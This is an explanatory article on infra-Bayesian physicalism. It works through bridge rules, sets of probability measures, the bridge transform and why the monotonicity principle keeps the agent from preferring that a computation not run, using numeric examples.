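# The monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian physicalism: why the agent cannot prefer that a computation not run

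## What is an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent, and what does it care about?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. Like other formal theories of decision, it gives an agent beliefs, a loss function (a number for each outcome, which the agent tries to keep low) and a rule for choosing a policy. Unusually, the loss depends only on which computations the universe runs and on what programs output. In the original form of the theory, the loss must also obey the monotonicity principle, which says that running additional computations can never increase it. Such an agent therefore cannot prefer that a computation not run, even if the computation is a simulated mind in pain.

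Infra-Bayesian physicalism combines two older projects, naturalized induction and infra-Bayesianism. Naturalized induction is the attempt to describe learning by a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision under severe ignorance, which Kosoy and Appel (who signs as Diffractor) announced in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application to physics, describes the combined framework as "still somewhat tentative".

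### Bridge rules

Formal models of ideal learning usually place the agent outside the world, connected to it only by the actions it sends and the observations it receives. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind from body. Rob Bensinger, whose essays set out the problem of naturalized induction, gives Solomonoff induction as the standard example. Solomonoff induction is an uncomputable procedure that considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data and gives the simpler ones more initial weight. AIXI, a well-known model of an ideal agent, uses it to choose actions.

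A Cartesian agent needs hypotheses that predict its own observations, and a physical theory alone does not supply them. Quantum field theory, for example, describes fields but does not specify which pixels light up when a particular robot turns its camera. The agent also needs a bridge rule, which translates between the quantities of the physical theory and the agent's own observations and actions.

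Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) uses a toy agent named Cai to show how much this translation can matter. Cai believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Tiles are black, white or gray and change by fixed laws, and Cai perceives its four neighbours as patches of cyan, yellow and magenta. One hypothesis gives Cai a simple colour code, in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta, but it needs complicated laws with exceptions to explain how the tiles change. A rival hypothesis adds an exception to the code, so that a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. It then needs only one law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different futures. A hypothesis can simplify its physics by complicating its bridge, or the reverse, so a learner needs some way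 to weigh the complexity of both. Bensinger warns that if bridges could be arbitrarily complex, one could defend the hypothesis that the universe is a single apricot, with each of its atoms bridged to some elaborate experience.

Kosoy explained why this troubles her when Daniel Filan interviewed her in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, in April 2022. Science relies on Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, but the bridge from quantum fields to a camera image is extremely complicated. The complete hypothesis that a Cartesian agent has to learn is therefore complex, even if the physics in it is simple. Bridge rules also privilege the agent's own viewpoint. If someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black, a Cartesian agent will give serious weight to the idea that the fine-structure constant, one of the basic constants of physics, changes whenever all the pixels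 are black, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of an event in its data. To a physicist, the event is a towel covering one camera among countless other objects, and a law of nature that mentioned it would be very contrived. A Cartesian agent also has trouble with evolution and cosmology, because they concern what happened before it had any observations, which its hypotheses don't cover.

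Learning a bridge rule is a serious difficulty, even though a Solomonoff learner makes only a limited number of wrong predictions before it learns the rule. The number is limited because the rule may be long but its length is fixed. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners may make far more mistakes. In a game where the agent must find an *n*-digit binary password, the hypothesis takes only *n* bits to state, but the number of attempts grows like 2ⁿ. Even a few wrong predictions can be the ones that matter. However, Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their own agents learn faster.

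A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from what Kosoy calls a bird's eye view, with no special place for the agent. The agent finds its position by searching the hypothetical universe for its own source code, which a program can know. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with the red room as input. It compares the case where the program returns "raise the left hand" with the case where it returns "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe is running the agent on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room. If the universe doesn't run the agent's code anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis, because its decisions make no difference there.

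### Beliefs as sets of measures

An agent inside the world is also smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete description of it. Bayesian learning has good guarantees when one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, but few otherwise. In an earlier interview with Filan, from March 2021, Kosoy gave this as the reason for infra-Bayesianism. Her usual illustration is an endless sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered ones have no pattern the agent can grasp. A Bayesian must put some probability distribution on the odd bits, and if that distribution is wrong, the error can also distort what the agent learns about the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include every distribution under which the even bits are all zero, which leaves the odd bits unspecified.

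A belief is a set of probability distributions. When only one event is in question, the set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The agent judges each policy by its worst-case expected loss, which is the largest expected loss over all the distributions in the set. It picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

For example, a grower must decide in the evening whether to cover a crop. Covering it costs 4, whatever the weather. Leaving it uncovered costs 10 if there is frost and nothing otherwise. The grower's belief contains two measures, one giving frost a probability of 10 percent and the other 60 percent.

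| Policy | Expected loss at 10% frost | Expected loss at 60% frost | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave uncovered | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The infra-Bayesian grower covers the crop. A Bayesian who gave the two measures equal weight would calculate a 35 percent chance of frost and an expected loss of 3.5 for the uncovered crop, and would leave it uncovered. Covering the crop guarantees an expected loss of no more than 4, whatever the true chance of frost between 10 and 60 percent.

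Economists and decision theorists used such sets, which they called imprecise probability, well before infra-Bayesianism. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) motivates them with experiments in which people put a lower price on a bet with unknown odds than on a similar bet with known odds. No single probability distribution reproduces this pattern. Under the worst-case rule, a bet that pays 100 is worth 100 times the lowest probability of winning that the belief allows. The rule also has a more principled justification, because it follows from natural axioms on preferences (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, 2026).

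Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a slightly wider class of sets. A measure θ on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome *x* a weight θ(*x*) of at least zero, and the weights add up to at most 1. An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of such measures that is closed (it contains its limit points) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), and that contains, along with any measure, every measure that is nowhere larger. For a loss function L, the worst-case expected loss is

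Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(*x*) L(*x*).

None of these conditions would change the grower's decision. Mixing the two measures gives chances of frost between 10 and 60 percent, and the uncovered crop still does worst at 60. Because the losses are non-negative, shrinking a measure can only lower the expected loss, so the shrunken measures don't affect the maximum.

The agent needs the shrunken measures when it supposes something to be true. To suppose that there will be no frost, the grower keeps only the measures in the set that give frost no weight. The 60 percent measure is reduced to one with 0.4 on "no frost" and 0 on frost, and the 10 percent measure to one with 0.9 on "no frost" and 0 on frost. A physicalist agent evaluates its policies the same way, by supposing in turn that its own program behaves in one way or another.

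The agent holds many hypotheses, each an ultracontribution, and still weights them with an ordinary prior. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages the results across hypotheses. If the grower gives even odds to the belief above and to a second hypothesis on which the chance of frost is exactly 10 percent, the loss for leaving the crop uncovered is half of 6 plus half of 1, or 3.5. This is lower than the loss of 4 for covering it, so the grower now leaves the crop uncovered.

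### Computational universes and manifest facts

Kosoy and Appel assume a finite set of programs with a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe, written *y*, assigns one output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most members of Γ are mathematically false. For example, in some of them a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 16. The agent must consider them because it does not know in advance what every program returns. Some real programs never halt and so return nothing, but each *y* still assigns them an output. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm because the agent will never encounter evidence about that output.

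A physicalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution over pairs of a computational universe and a state of the physical world. The important part is how it relates the two. When a computer is about to display the result of a calculation, the agent may not know the result or which digits will appear on the screen, but it is sure the digits will match the result. An operation called the bridge transform uses such relationships to determine which computations the physical world runs.

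In the theory, the answer is a set of computational universes. This set, called the manifest facts and written α, contains every member of Γ that physics doesn't rule out. A program runs when it has the same output in every member of α, meaning that the physical world determines its output.

Two programs, P and Q, are enough to see how this works. Each returns 0 or 1, so Γ has four members, which one can write as 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output first. Suppose that both programs in fact return 0, so that *y* is 00. Physics cannot rule out the truth, so α must contain 00, and eight sets do:

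| Manifest facts α | What the physical world settles |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing: neither program runs |
| {00, 01} | P returns 0: P runs, Q does not |
| {00, 10} | Q returns 0: Q runs, P does not |
| {00} | Both outputs: both programs run |
| {00, 11} | P and Q return the same output, but not which |
| {00, 01, 10} | P and Q do not both return 1 |
| {00, 01, 11} | If P returns 1, so does Q |
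| {00, 10, 11} | If Q returns 1, so does P |

A smaller α means that more computations run, because α is the set of possibilities that remain, and each computation the universe runs rules some of them out. α is all of Γ if no computations run and contains only *y* if all of them do.

"Smaller" here means contained in the other set. Counting members would not work, because {00, 01} and {00, 11} both have two members, but P runs in the first and no program runs in the second. The lower four rows of the table show why the theory uses sets of universes instead of a list of running programs. Physics can settle a relation between two outputs, or exclude one combination of them, without settling either output. In such cases, saying that a program "runs" or doesn't is a convenient simplification.

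The loss function L takes a pair (*y*, α), where *y* is a member of α, and returns a number. With two programs there are 32 such pairs, eight for each of the four computational universes. The agent can care both about what a program would return, which *y* determines, and about whether the universe runs it, which α determines.

### Why computations carry the value

A loss on (*y*, α) needs no translation between hypotheses, because programs and their outputs are the same under every hypothesis. A loss on physical states would need one, because each hypothesis may describe physics in its own vocabulary. One may use tennis balls and people, another atoms, another quantum fields, and a loss function written for one vocabulary doesn't apply to states in the others. Each hypothesis could be required to include a translation from its physical states into the terms the agent values, such as paperclips,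 but this would be another bridge rule, with the same problems as before. The hypotheses would become more complex, and the agent would have to take seriously the idea that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red, since "all the paperclips are red" would now be a short description.

Kosoy gave Filan several examples of what such an agent can care about. A selfish agent wants the universe to run its own source code on inputs in which it takes a nice bath and eats something tasty. A physicalist paperclip maximizer picks a model of physics in which paperclips are defined, and wants the universe to run that model's computations with many paperclips in it. A sociable agent can treat other people, or a whole society, as programs and care how those programs run. None of these agents has to observe what it cares about, whereas a Cartesian agent's loss depends on its own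 actions and observations.

This commits the theory to a thorough computationalism, in which a thing and a simulation of it count the same. Filan asked about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world whose computers simulate a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss could not really distinguish the two. She acknowledged that one may find this objectionable, or may find it liberating because it removes the question of whether we live in a simulation. Someone who thinks that the physical stuff matters in itself will reject the theory on this point, before considering the monotonicity principle.

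The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, which yields a belief about the pairs (*y*, α), and drops the physical vocabulary. It then combines the results according to its prior, supposes in turn that it follows each available policy, and chooses the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This procedure does not specify how L should change when α shrinks, which is what the monotonicity principle addresses.

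## What exactly does the monotonicity principle say?

The monotonicity principle requires that the loss never go up when α shrinks and the outputs of programs stay the same. In symbols, for every computational universe *y* and any two sets of manifest facts α and α′ that contain it,

if α ⊆ α′, then L(*y*, α) ≤ L(*y*, α′).

The larger set α′ leaves more possibilities open, so no more computations run there than under α, and the loss must be at least as high. For the programs P and Q, which both return 0, the principle gives

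L(00, {00}) ≤ L(00, {00, 01}) ≤ L(00, Γ).

Running both programs is at least as good as running only P, which is at least as good as running neither. Kosoy roughly summarizes the principle as the more computations the universe runs, the better. This slightly overstates the requirement, because the principle permits indifference. An agent whose loss doesn't depend on α also satisfies it.

The loss cannot rise when more computations run. Kosoy and Appel's term "non-decreasing" is easy to misread as the opposite, but it describes how the loss changes with α, which grows when physics determines less about the outputs of computations. For a utility function, where higher is better, the inequality flips, so utility cannot fall when more computations run.

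Under the monotonicity principle, the agent cannot regard any program as a bad one that it doesn't want to run. Kosoy gave this explanation on AXRP after the interviewer, Filan, interpreted the principle roughly as a demand for consistency, either for computation or against it. Filan imagined one program that is a happy man living a fun life and another that is an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist, and concluded that the agent must want both to run or want neither to run. The word "monotonic" can also suggest this reading, but an agent that consistently wanted as little computation as possible would violate the principle throughout.

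### The red room and the green room

A reader of the 2021 work asked Kosoy to explain the principle without symbols, and their exchange produced this example. An agent cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it cannot experience going from one room to the other. Each experience corresponds to one program, the agent's code with that room as input. The universe might run both programs, only the red one, only the green one, or neither.

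With the outputs of the programs held fixed, the principle imposes four inequalities:

- L(neither) ≥ L(red only)
- L(neither) ≥ L(green only)
- L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(green only) ≥ L(both)

So "neither" must be the worst case and "both" the best, though either can tie with another case. Very different agents can satisfy all four inequalities, as in the two columns of invented numbers below.

| What the universe runs | Loss of the first agent | Loss of the second agent |
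|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 10 | 10 |
| Red room only | 8 | 1 |
| Green room only | 4 | 9 |
| Both programs | 2 | 1 |

The red room lowers the first agent's loss by 2 and the green room lowers it by 6, whether or not the other program runs. The second agent much prefers the red room, and if it has the red room, adding the green room doesn't change its loss. If the agents had to choose between a universe with only a red room and one with only a green room, the first would choose green and the second red.

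Kosoy gave this example to correct a reader's suggestion that the principle sets a baseline. In the reader's account, the agent would start with a loss that reflects how little can happen in the part of the universe it cares about, then adjust that loss up or down for its particular likes and dislikes. Kosoy answered that the principle is only an inequality and doesn't set a baseline.

The principle applies to the final loss, after all the agent's likes and dislikes have been included. If it applied only to a baseline, the agent could still prefer that a program not run. Suppose the baseline loss is 10 if neither program runs, 5 if one runs and 0 if both do, and that the agent's dislike of the red room adds 8 whenever the red program runs. The totals are then 10 for neither, 13 for red only, 5 for green only and 8 for both. Red only is now worse than neither, and both is worse than green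 only, so two of the four inequalities fail.

If the loss, like the first agent's, is a sum in which each program contributes a fixed amount when it runs, the principle means that no program may contribute a positive amount. Kosoy allows such sums, but the loss functions she and Appel constructed in 2021 take a minimum instead. She considered the minimum less extreme, and the choice between them matters for agents with several copies. The second agent's loss for "both" is also a minimum, the smaller of 1 and 9. The agent may have any loss function that satisfies the inequality, including one that uses neither construction.

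### What the agent may still prefer

The principle applies to two sets of manifest facts only if one contains the other. Neither "red only" nor "green only" contains the other, because moving between them stops one program and starts another, so the agent can rank them either way. The number of programs doesn't matter, so an agent can prefer a universe that runs one program it cares about to a universe that runs a billion others but not that one.

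With the programs P and Q, the eight sets of manifest facts that contain a given *y* form 28 pairs. In 19 of these pairs, one set contains the other, and the principle forbids a higher loss for the smaller set. The principle does not constrain the other nine pairs. One of them consists of {00, 01}, where P runs, and {00, 11}, where neither program runs but physics determines that their outputs agree. An agent may prefer the second set, even though a program runs only in the first. The second set lacks the fact that P returns 0 but includes a fact about how the two outputs are related.

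The principle also makes no comparison between different computational universes, so the loss can depend on what programs output in any way at all. Suppose that P simulates a chess match and returns 1 if the agent's favourite player wins and 0 if she loses. The agent has no control over the result. The following losses obey the principle:

| | P runs | P does not run |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite wins (P returns 1) | 1 | 2 |
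| The favourite loses (P returns 0) | 9 | 10 |

The principle requires only that, in each row, the loss on the left be no higher than the loss on the right. The agent gives a loss of 9 to a match that runs and ends in defeat, and 2 to a match that never runs but would have ended in victory. These cases differ in what P returns as well as in whether it runs, so the lower loss doesn't show that the agent prefers the match not to run.

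The agent cannot exploit the difference by preventing the match, either. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the April 2025 post that reformulated the theory, explains that the agent cannot be confident of a program's output under a hypothesis in which the program doesn't run. If the agent believes that the match doesn't run and that the favourite might have won it, it must also allow that she might have lost. The worst-case loss is then 10, which is higher than the loss if the match runs and she loses.

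### Partial running and entanglement

The red-room example treats what runs as a list of programs, which, as Kosoy warned, is only an approximation.

The conditions for a simple program not to run are strict. If two members of α disagree about the product of 7 and 9, nothing in the physical universe can depend on which of them is right. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this would mean that nobody had ever multiplied 7 by 9 on a working calculator or in their head, and that 63 objects had never been arranged in a 7-by-9 grid.

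A program runs partially when the physical world rules out some of its possible outputs but leaves more than one. For example, suppose a program returns the remainder when some enormous number is divided by 3, and the true remainder is 1. If the physical world contains evidence that the number isn't divisible by 3, but no other evidence about the remainder, then 1 and 2 are both still possible outputs and the program runs partially. A program with only two possible outputs cannot run partially by itself, because ruling out one leaves only the other.

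Partial knowledge of this kind is common. Someone who dislikes getting wet can work out that standing in a thunderstorm would be unpleasant without running the full computation of their brain in the storm. Their conclusion rules out many possible outputs of that computation but leaves more than one. Running partially is different from running with some probability. When a program runs partially, a single α excludes some of its outputs. When it runs with probability one half, half of the belief's weight is on an α in which the program runs and half is on an α in which it doesn't.

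Entanglement concerns how the outputs of several programs are related. If the only physical trace of P and Q is a lamp that is lit exactly when their outputs agree, then α is {00, 11} when the lamp is lit. Neither program runs, but the lamp rules out two of the four possible output pairs. Any physical event that then settles P's output also settles Q's, so the two programs can only start running together.

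The monotonicity principle also covers these smaller facts. Lighting the lamp cannot raise the loss, even though no program has started to run, and neither can evidence that the enormous number isn't divisible by 3. Strictly, the principle concerns facts about outputs, and "running another program can't make things worse" is a special case. An agent may still care only about complete runs. A loss that depends only on the list of running programs, and never rises when programs are added to it, satisfies the full principle, because shrinking α can add programs to the list but cannot remove any.

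### Why an exact duplicate adds nothing

Suppose one server runs P, and someone switches on a second server that runs P on the same input. The first server has already settled P's output, so running P again rules out no further possibilities. If nothing else changes, the set α and the loss stay the same. The loss doesn't depend on how often or where a computation runs. In the red-room example, it depends on whether the agent sees a red room, not on where the agent is when it sees one.

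Kosoy doesn't regard this as a loss of information, because she thinks the number of copies isn't well defined. In the first of several cases she gave Filan, two servers in different rooms run the same AI, which looks like two copies. The servers could also stand side by side in one room, or a single machine could compute every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. Somewhere in this series, it stops being clear whether there are two copies or one. A computer with thicker wires raises the same problem. For a physicalist agent, the universe either runs a computation or doesn't, perhaps with some probability.

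Copies of a computation count as one only if they are exact duplicates. If the universe runs the agent's code on a red room and also on a green room, two different computations run, and the loss can take both into account. Kosoy has also allowed that the number of identical copies can matter indirectly. The agent may care about a larger computation that two identical copies take part in, and that computation might not run if there were only one copy.

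*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critical post on LessWrong, accepts this part of the theory. Its author finds it reasonable that torturing exact clones of a person who has already been tortured makes things no worse, and reports that most people asked about it agreed. The post also considers a compromise in which the badness grows only as the logarithm or square root of the number of clones. A loss on (*y*, α) cannot express this compromise directly, since α contains no count. A utilitarian who thinks that a thousand identical pains are a thousand times as bad as one will object more strongly.

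Neither objection depends on the monotonicity principle. A duplicate computation doesn't change α, so it wouldn't change the loss even if the inequality didn't hold. The principle becomes relevant when a new computation differs from those already running, because it implies that adding the new computation can't increase the loss.

### Two uses of the name

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel used "monotonicity principle" to mean the requirement on the loss function. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the term for a property of the agent's beliefs called downward closure, which means that whenever a belief allows some set of computations to run, it also allows more computations to run. "Downward" refers to α, which gets smaller as more computations run.

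Downward closure is the reason for the requirement on the loss, because an agent with such beliefs gains nothing from a loss that breaks the rule. But the agent's beliefs and values are separate parts of the theory, so a change can affect one without the other. The 2025 reformulation changes the beliefs, which removes the justification for restricting the loss.

Kosoy and Appel also call every ultracontribution "downward closed", because it contains the shrunken versions of its measures. This weaker condition only allows weight to be removed from outcomes. Downward closure in α allows weight to be moved from an outcome (*y*, α) to one with the same *y* and a smaller α, in which more computations may run. Not every ultracontribution is downward closed in α, but every belief that the 2021 bridge transform produces is.

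## Why can the agent never rule out that a computation is running?

The bridge transform turns a physicalist hypothesis Θ into a belief about which programs run. In the 2021 theory, this belief always includes the possibility that every program runs. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never certain that it isn't. Kosoy told Filan that the closest the agent can come to ruling out a program is not knowing whether it is running.

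This follows in a few lines from the definition of the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel also wanted this property because of how a belief should change when the agent describes the world in more detail.

### How the bridge transform works

Intuitively, a program isn't running if its output could have been different while everything physical stayed the same. The bridge transform applies this idea to measures over triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *x* is the physical state. The new belief, Br(Θ), contains every measure that meets two conditions.

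The first condition is that the measure gives weight only to triples in which *y* belongs to α. The second is a test that changes the outputs of programs. Let *s* be any rule that replaces each computational universe *y* with a computational universe *s*(*y*), which may be *y* itself. The test has three steps:

1. In every triple, replace *y* with *s*(*y*), and leave α and *x* as they are.
2. Discard the weight of every triple in which *s*(*y*) is not in α.
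3. Drop α, which leaves a measure over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state.

The measure that remains must belong to Θ, and this must hold for every rule *s*. In symbols, if θ is the measure under test, the remaining measure is

θₛ(*y*′, *x*) = Σ θ(*y*, α, *x*), summed over all *y* and α with *s*(*y*) = *y*′ and *y*′ ∈ α.

A single program with two possible outputs has four such rules. The programs P and Q, with four computational universes between them, have 256.

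For example, suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a computer displays the result. The agent has no idea what the output is but is sure the screen will match it. Θ then contains every measure that gives weight only to the pairs (0, screen shows 0) and (1, screen shows 1). Under a second hypothesis, the screen stays blank whatever the program returns, so Θ contains every measure on the pairs (0, blank) and (1, blank). The table shows the test for four measures, each with all its weight on one triple. The program runs if α is {0} and doesn't run if α is {0, 1}.

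| Hypothesis | Triple | After changing the output from 0 to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen shows the output | (0, {0, 1}, shows 0) | (1, shows 0), which Θ excludes | Fails |
| Screen shows the output | (0, {0}, shows 0) | Nothing remains, because 1 is not in {0} | Passes |
| Screen stays blank | (0, {0, 1}, blank) | (1, blank), which Θ allows | Passes |
| Screen stays blank | (0, {0}, blank) | Nothing remains, because 1 is not in {0} | Passes |

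Every ultracontribution contains the zero measure, so a measure with no weight left always passes. The rules that leave the output at 0 cause no difficulty in any of the four cases.

If the screen shows the output, the program must be running. If the screen stays blank, the program may not be running, but the last row shows that it still could be. The test never rejects a triple on the grounds that too much is running.

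The test does set a minimum on what runs, because α can contain only computational universes that Θ allows together with the physical state. In the earlier example of a lamp that is lit exactly when P and Q agree, a lit lamp is compatible with 00 and 11, so {00, 11} is the largest α that passes. Adding 01 would make it fail under the rule that changes 00 to 01. But {00}, in which both programs run, also passes. The lamp therefore guarantees that physics determines at least whether the outputs agree, but physics may determine more.

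Kosoy and Appel say they didn't originally arrive at the definition through this intuition. They justify it mainly by its mathematical properties, several of which serve as checks. Dropping α from Br(Θ) leaves exactly Θ, so the transform adds a belief about which computations run without changing the beliefs about outputs and physics. Treating the manifest facts as the physical state and applying the transform again gives no new information about computations. If one program's output is a function of another's, the agent can leave the first program out of the calculation and work out its output at the end.

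### When the output affects physics only some of the time

A program's output may also change the chances of physical events without determining them. Suppose a machine has a warning light, and the probability that it is on depends on what a program returns:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| The program returns 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The program returns 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.6 |

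The agent again has no idea what the program returns. The total variation distance measures how different the two distributions are. It is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

*d* = ½ Σₓ |φ₀(*x*) − φ₁(*x*)| = ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2,

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the distributions for outputs 0 and 1. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no physical state is possible under both.

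Kosoy and Appel prove that the largest probability the belief allows for the program not running is 1 − *d*, which is 0.8 here. This is also the sum of the bottom row of the table, which is the overlap between the two distributions.

An example with two possible mechanisms behind the light shows why. With probability 0.8, a random process unrelated to the program turns the light on one time in four. With probability 0.2, a wire carries the program's output to the light, which is on for 1 and off for 0. If the program returns 0, the light is on with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If it returns 1, the wire adds another 0.2, which makes 0.4. These are exactly the probabilities in the table, and the program makes a physical difference only when the wire is in use.

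The test confirms that 0.8 is possible. For example, a measure under which the program returns 0 can put 0.2 on the light being on and 0.6 on the light being off, both with the program not running, and 0.2 on the light being off with the program running. Changing the output to 1 discards the 0.2 for the program running. The other weights, 0.2 for on and 0.6 for off, are no larger than the table's probabilities for output 1, so the measure passes.

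No measure can put a total weight of more than 0.8 on the program not running. If the program doesn't run, α contains both outputs, so changing the output never removes weight from such triples. Changing every output to 0 shows that the weight on "not running, light on" is at most 0.2, and changing every output to 1 shows that the weight on "not running, light off" is at most 0.6.

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said more loosely that the overlap determines the probability that the universe is running the program. The theorem sets only a lower limit on that probability. In the example, the agent's belief allows any probability from 0.2 to 1, because the random process might depend on the program in a way that the hypothesis doesn't describe.

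The same calculation explains why the agent applies the transform to each hypothesis before averaging. Suppose a screen shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite digit under another. The program certainly runs under each hypothesis. If the agent first mixed the two in equal parts, the screen would show 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the program returned. The distance would then be 0, and the program might not be running. Applying the transform first preserves the dependence on the program's output that both hypotheses contain, because each hypothesis keeps its own set of physical states.

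### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

In all these examples, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output, which means its belief contains distributions that give the output different probabilities. This uncertainty is essential because, with a single probability distribution, the bridge transform would count practically every program as running.

In the blank-screen example, suppose that a Bayesian agent gives the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. Θ now contains only this distribution and the measures that are nowhere larger. The measure that puts one half on (0, {0, 1}, blank) and one half on (1, {0, 1}, blank) describes the program not running, and it fails even though the output still makes no difference to the screen. The rule that changes every output to 0 moves all the weight to (0, blank), which then has weight 1, but no measure in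 Θ gives (0, blank) more than one half.

The same thing happens with any single distribution. Suppose a measure has total weight 1 and gives some weight to a triple (*y*, α, *x*) in which α contains a second computational universe, *y*′. Before any outputs change, the measure must match the agent's distribution exactly. The rule that changes *y* to *y*′ and leaves everything else alone adds weight to the pair (*y*′, *x*), which already has all the weight the distribution allows, so the measure fails. To pass, it must give weight only to triples in which α contains nothing but *y*, which means that every program runs. In Kosoy's example, such an agent always answers yes when asked whether the universe is running 2 + 2.

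Measures with total weight below 1 are a partial exception, because the missing weight leaves room for the change. In the example, a measure whose only weight is one half on the program not running would pass. But no complete probability distribution over the triples leaves any program unrun.

The problem disappears under Knightian uncertainty because Θ contains a measure with all its weight on output 0 and another with all its weight on output 1. Changing one output to the other turns one permitted measure into another.

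The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own program to compare its policies fairly. Supposing that it follows a policy shrinks its measures, just as supposing that there would be no frost shrank the grower's. If a single distribution gave raising the left hand a probability of 0.99, supposing that the agent raises its right hand would leave a total weight of 0.01. The expected loss would then be close to zero whatever happened next, so almost any sufficiently unlikely policy would look excellent. This does not happen if the agent's belief allows full weight on each of its possible policies.

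### Why more computations can always run

To prove that Br(Θ) is downward closed in α, we start with a measure that passes the test and move some of its weight from (*y*, α, *x*) to (*y*, α′, *x*), where α′ is a subset of α that still contains *y*. The new measure must also meet both conditions.

The first condition holds because *y* is in α′. The second must hold for every rule *s*. If *s*(*y*) is in α′, the moved weight ends up on the pair (*s*(*y*), *x*), as it did before the move. If *s*(*y*) is not in α′, the test discards the moved weight. Every universe outside α is also outside α′, so the move never makes the test discard less. The remaining measure is therefore nowhere larger than the one that remained before the move, which was in Θ. Like any ultracontribution, Θ then contains the remaining measure too, so the new measure passes.

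One can repeat the move until each α contains only *y*, so every measure in Θ has a counterpart in Br(Θ) under which all programs run. The proof does not depend on which programs these are or what the hypothesis is about.

Suppose a hypothesis describes a world with a single red room, in which the agent's body raises whichever hand its program returns. LR is the policy "left in a red room, right in a green room", and LL, RL and RR are defined likewise. If the left hand goes up, the physical state is compatible with LL and LR. The largest possible α is {LL, LR}, in which the agent's code runs on the red room but not on a green one. However, the belief also allows {LL} and {LR}, in which the code runs on both. The agent is certain that the universe runs its code on the red room, but it can't rule out that the universe also runs it on a green room, even though the hypothesis contains no green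 room.

Kosoy and Appel check their theory in the same way against ordinary Cartesian hypotheses, which they translate into physicalist form. Under a translated hypothesis, the agent's code certainly runs on every history of actions and observations that occurs. The belief is again closed downward, so the code may also run on other histories.

This claim is about which extra computations the belief allows, not how probable they are. The agent need not expect a green room to exist. But because it judges each policy by the worst case, it must consider that possibility whenever a green room would raise its loss. This is how a property of its beliefs affects its preferences.

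### Why Kosoy and Appel wanted this property

A blank screen doesn't show that the computer is idle. The program may be running in memory, with its output stored as an electric charge that is low for 0 and high for 1. An agent whose hypothesis describes only the screen would conclude that the program may or may not be running. With a finer hypothesis that also described the charge, it would conclude that the program is certainly running.

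In this case, the agent's belief has narrowed from two possibilities to one. It could narrow this way only because the coarse belief already included the possibility that the program was running. If the agent had concluded from the blank screen that the program was not running, describing the computer in more detail would have introduced a possibility that its earlier belief excluded. Kosoy and Appel hold that learning more should never do this, and they prove that the bridge transform meets this requirement for both kinds of refinement.

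The first kind rules out possibilities. If Θ₁ is contained in Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is contained in Br(Θ₂), because the test depends only on whether certain measures belong to the hypothesis, and any measure in Θ₁ is also in Θ₂. For example, suppose the screen stays blank but the agent narrows its hypothesis to the cases where the program returns 0. The triple (0, {0, 1}, blank) now fails the test, since Θ₁ excludes output 1, and only (0, {0}, blank) is left. The program must run under the narrower hypothesis, so the wider one must also allow for the program running.

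The second kind describes the physical world in finer detail, for example by including the charge in the memory. If the agent applies the transform to the fine description and then drops the extra detail, the result is always contained in the belief it would have reached from the coarse description alone. The proof again uses the test. If changing the outputs leads to a measure that the fine hypothesis allows, then dropping the extra detail gives a measure that the coarse hypothesis allows.

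The second requirement largely forces any similar transform to be downward closed. In the most detailed refinement possible, the physical state includes a written list of every program's output, so every program certainly runs. If dropping detail must always lead to something the coarse belief allows, the coarse belief has to include the possibility that every program runs. Likewise, if the state lists only some programs' outputs, the coarse belief has to include the possibility that those programs all run.

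Some extra detail leaves the belief about which computations run unchanged, because the finer state depends on the programs only through the coarse state. For example, an agent that added the positions of randomly scattered dust to its description of the computer would learn nothing new about the program.

Kosoy told Filan that refinement has no natural end. A description in terms of quantum fields might be a coarse summary of something smaller, and that smaller structure might encode large numbers of suffering people. An infra-Bayesian physicalist can't rule this out, because no description is guaranteed to be the last one.

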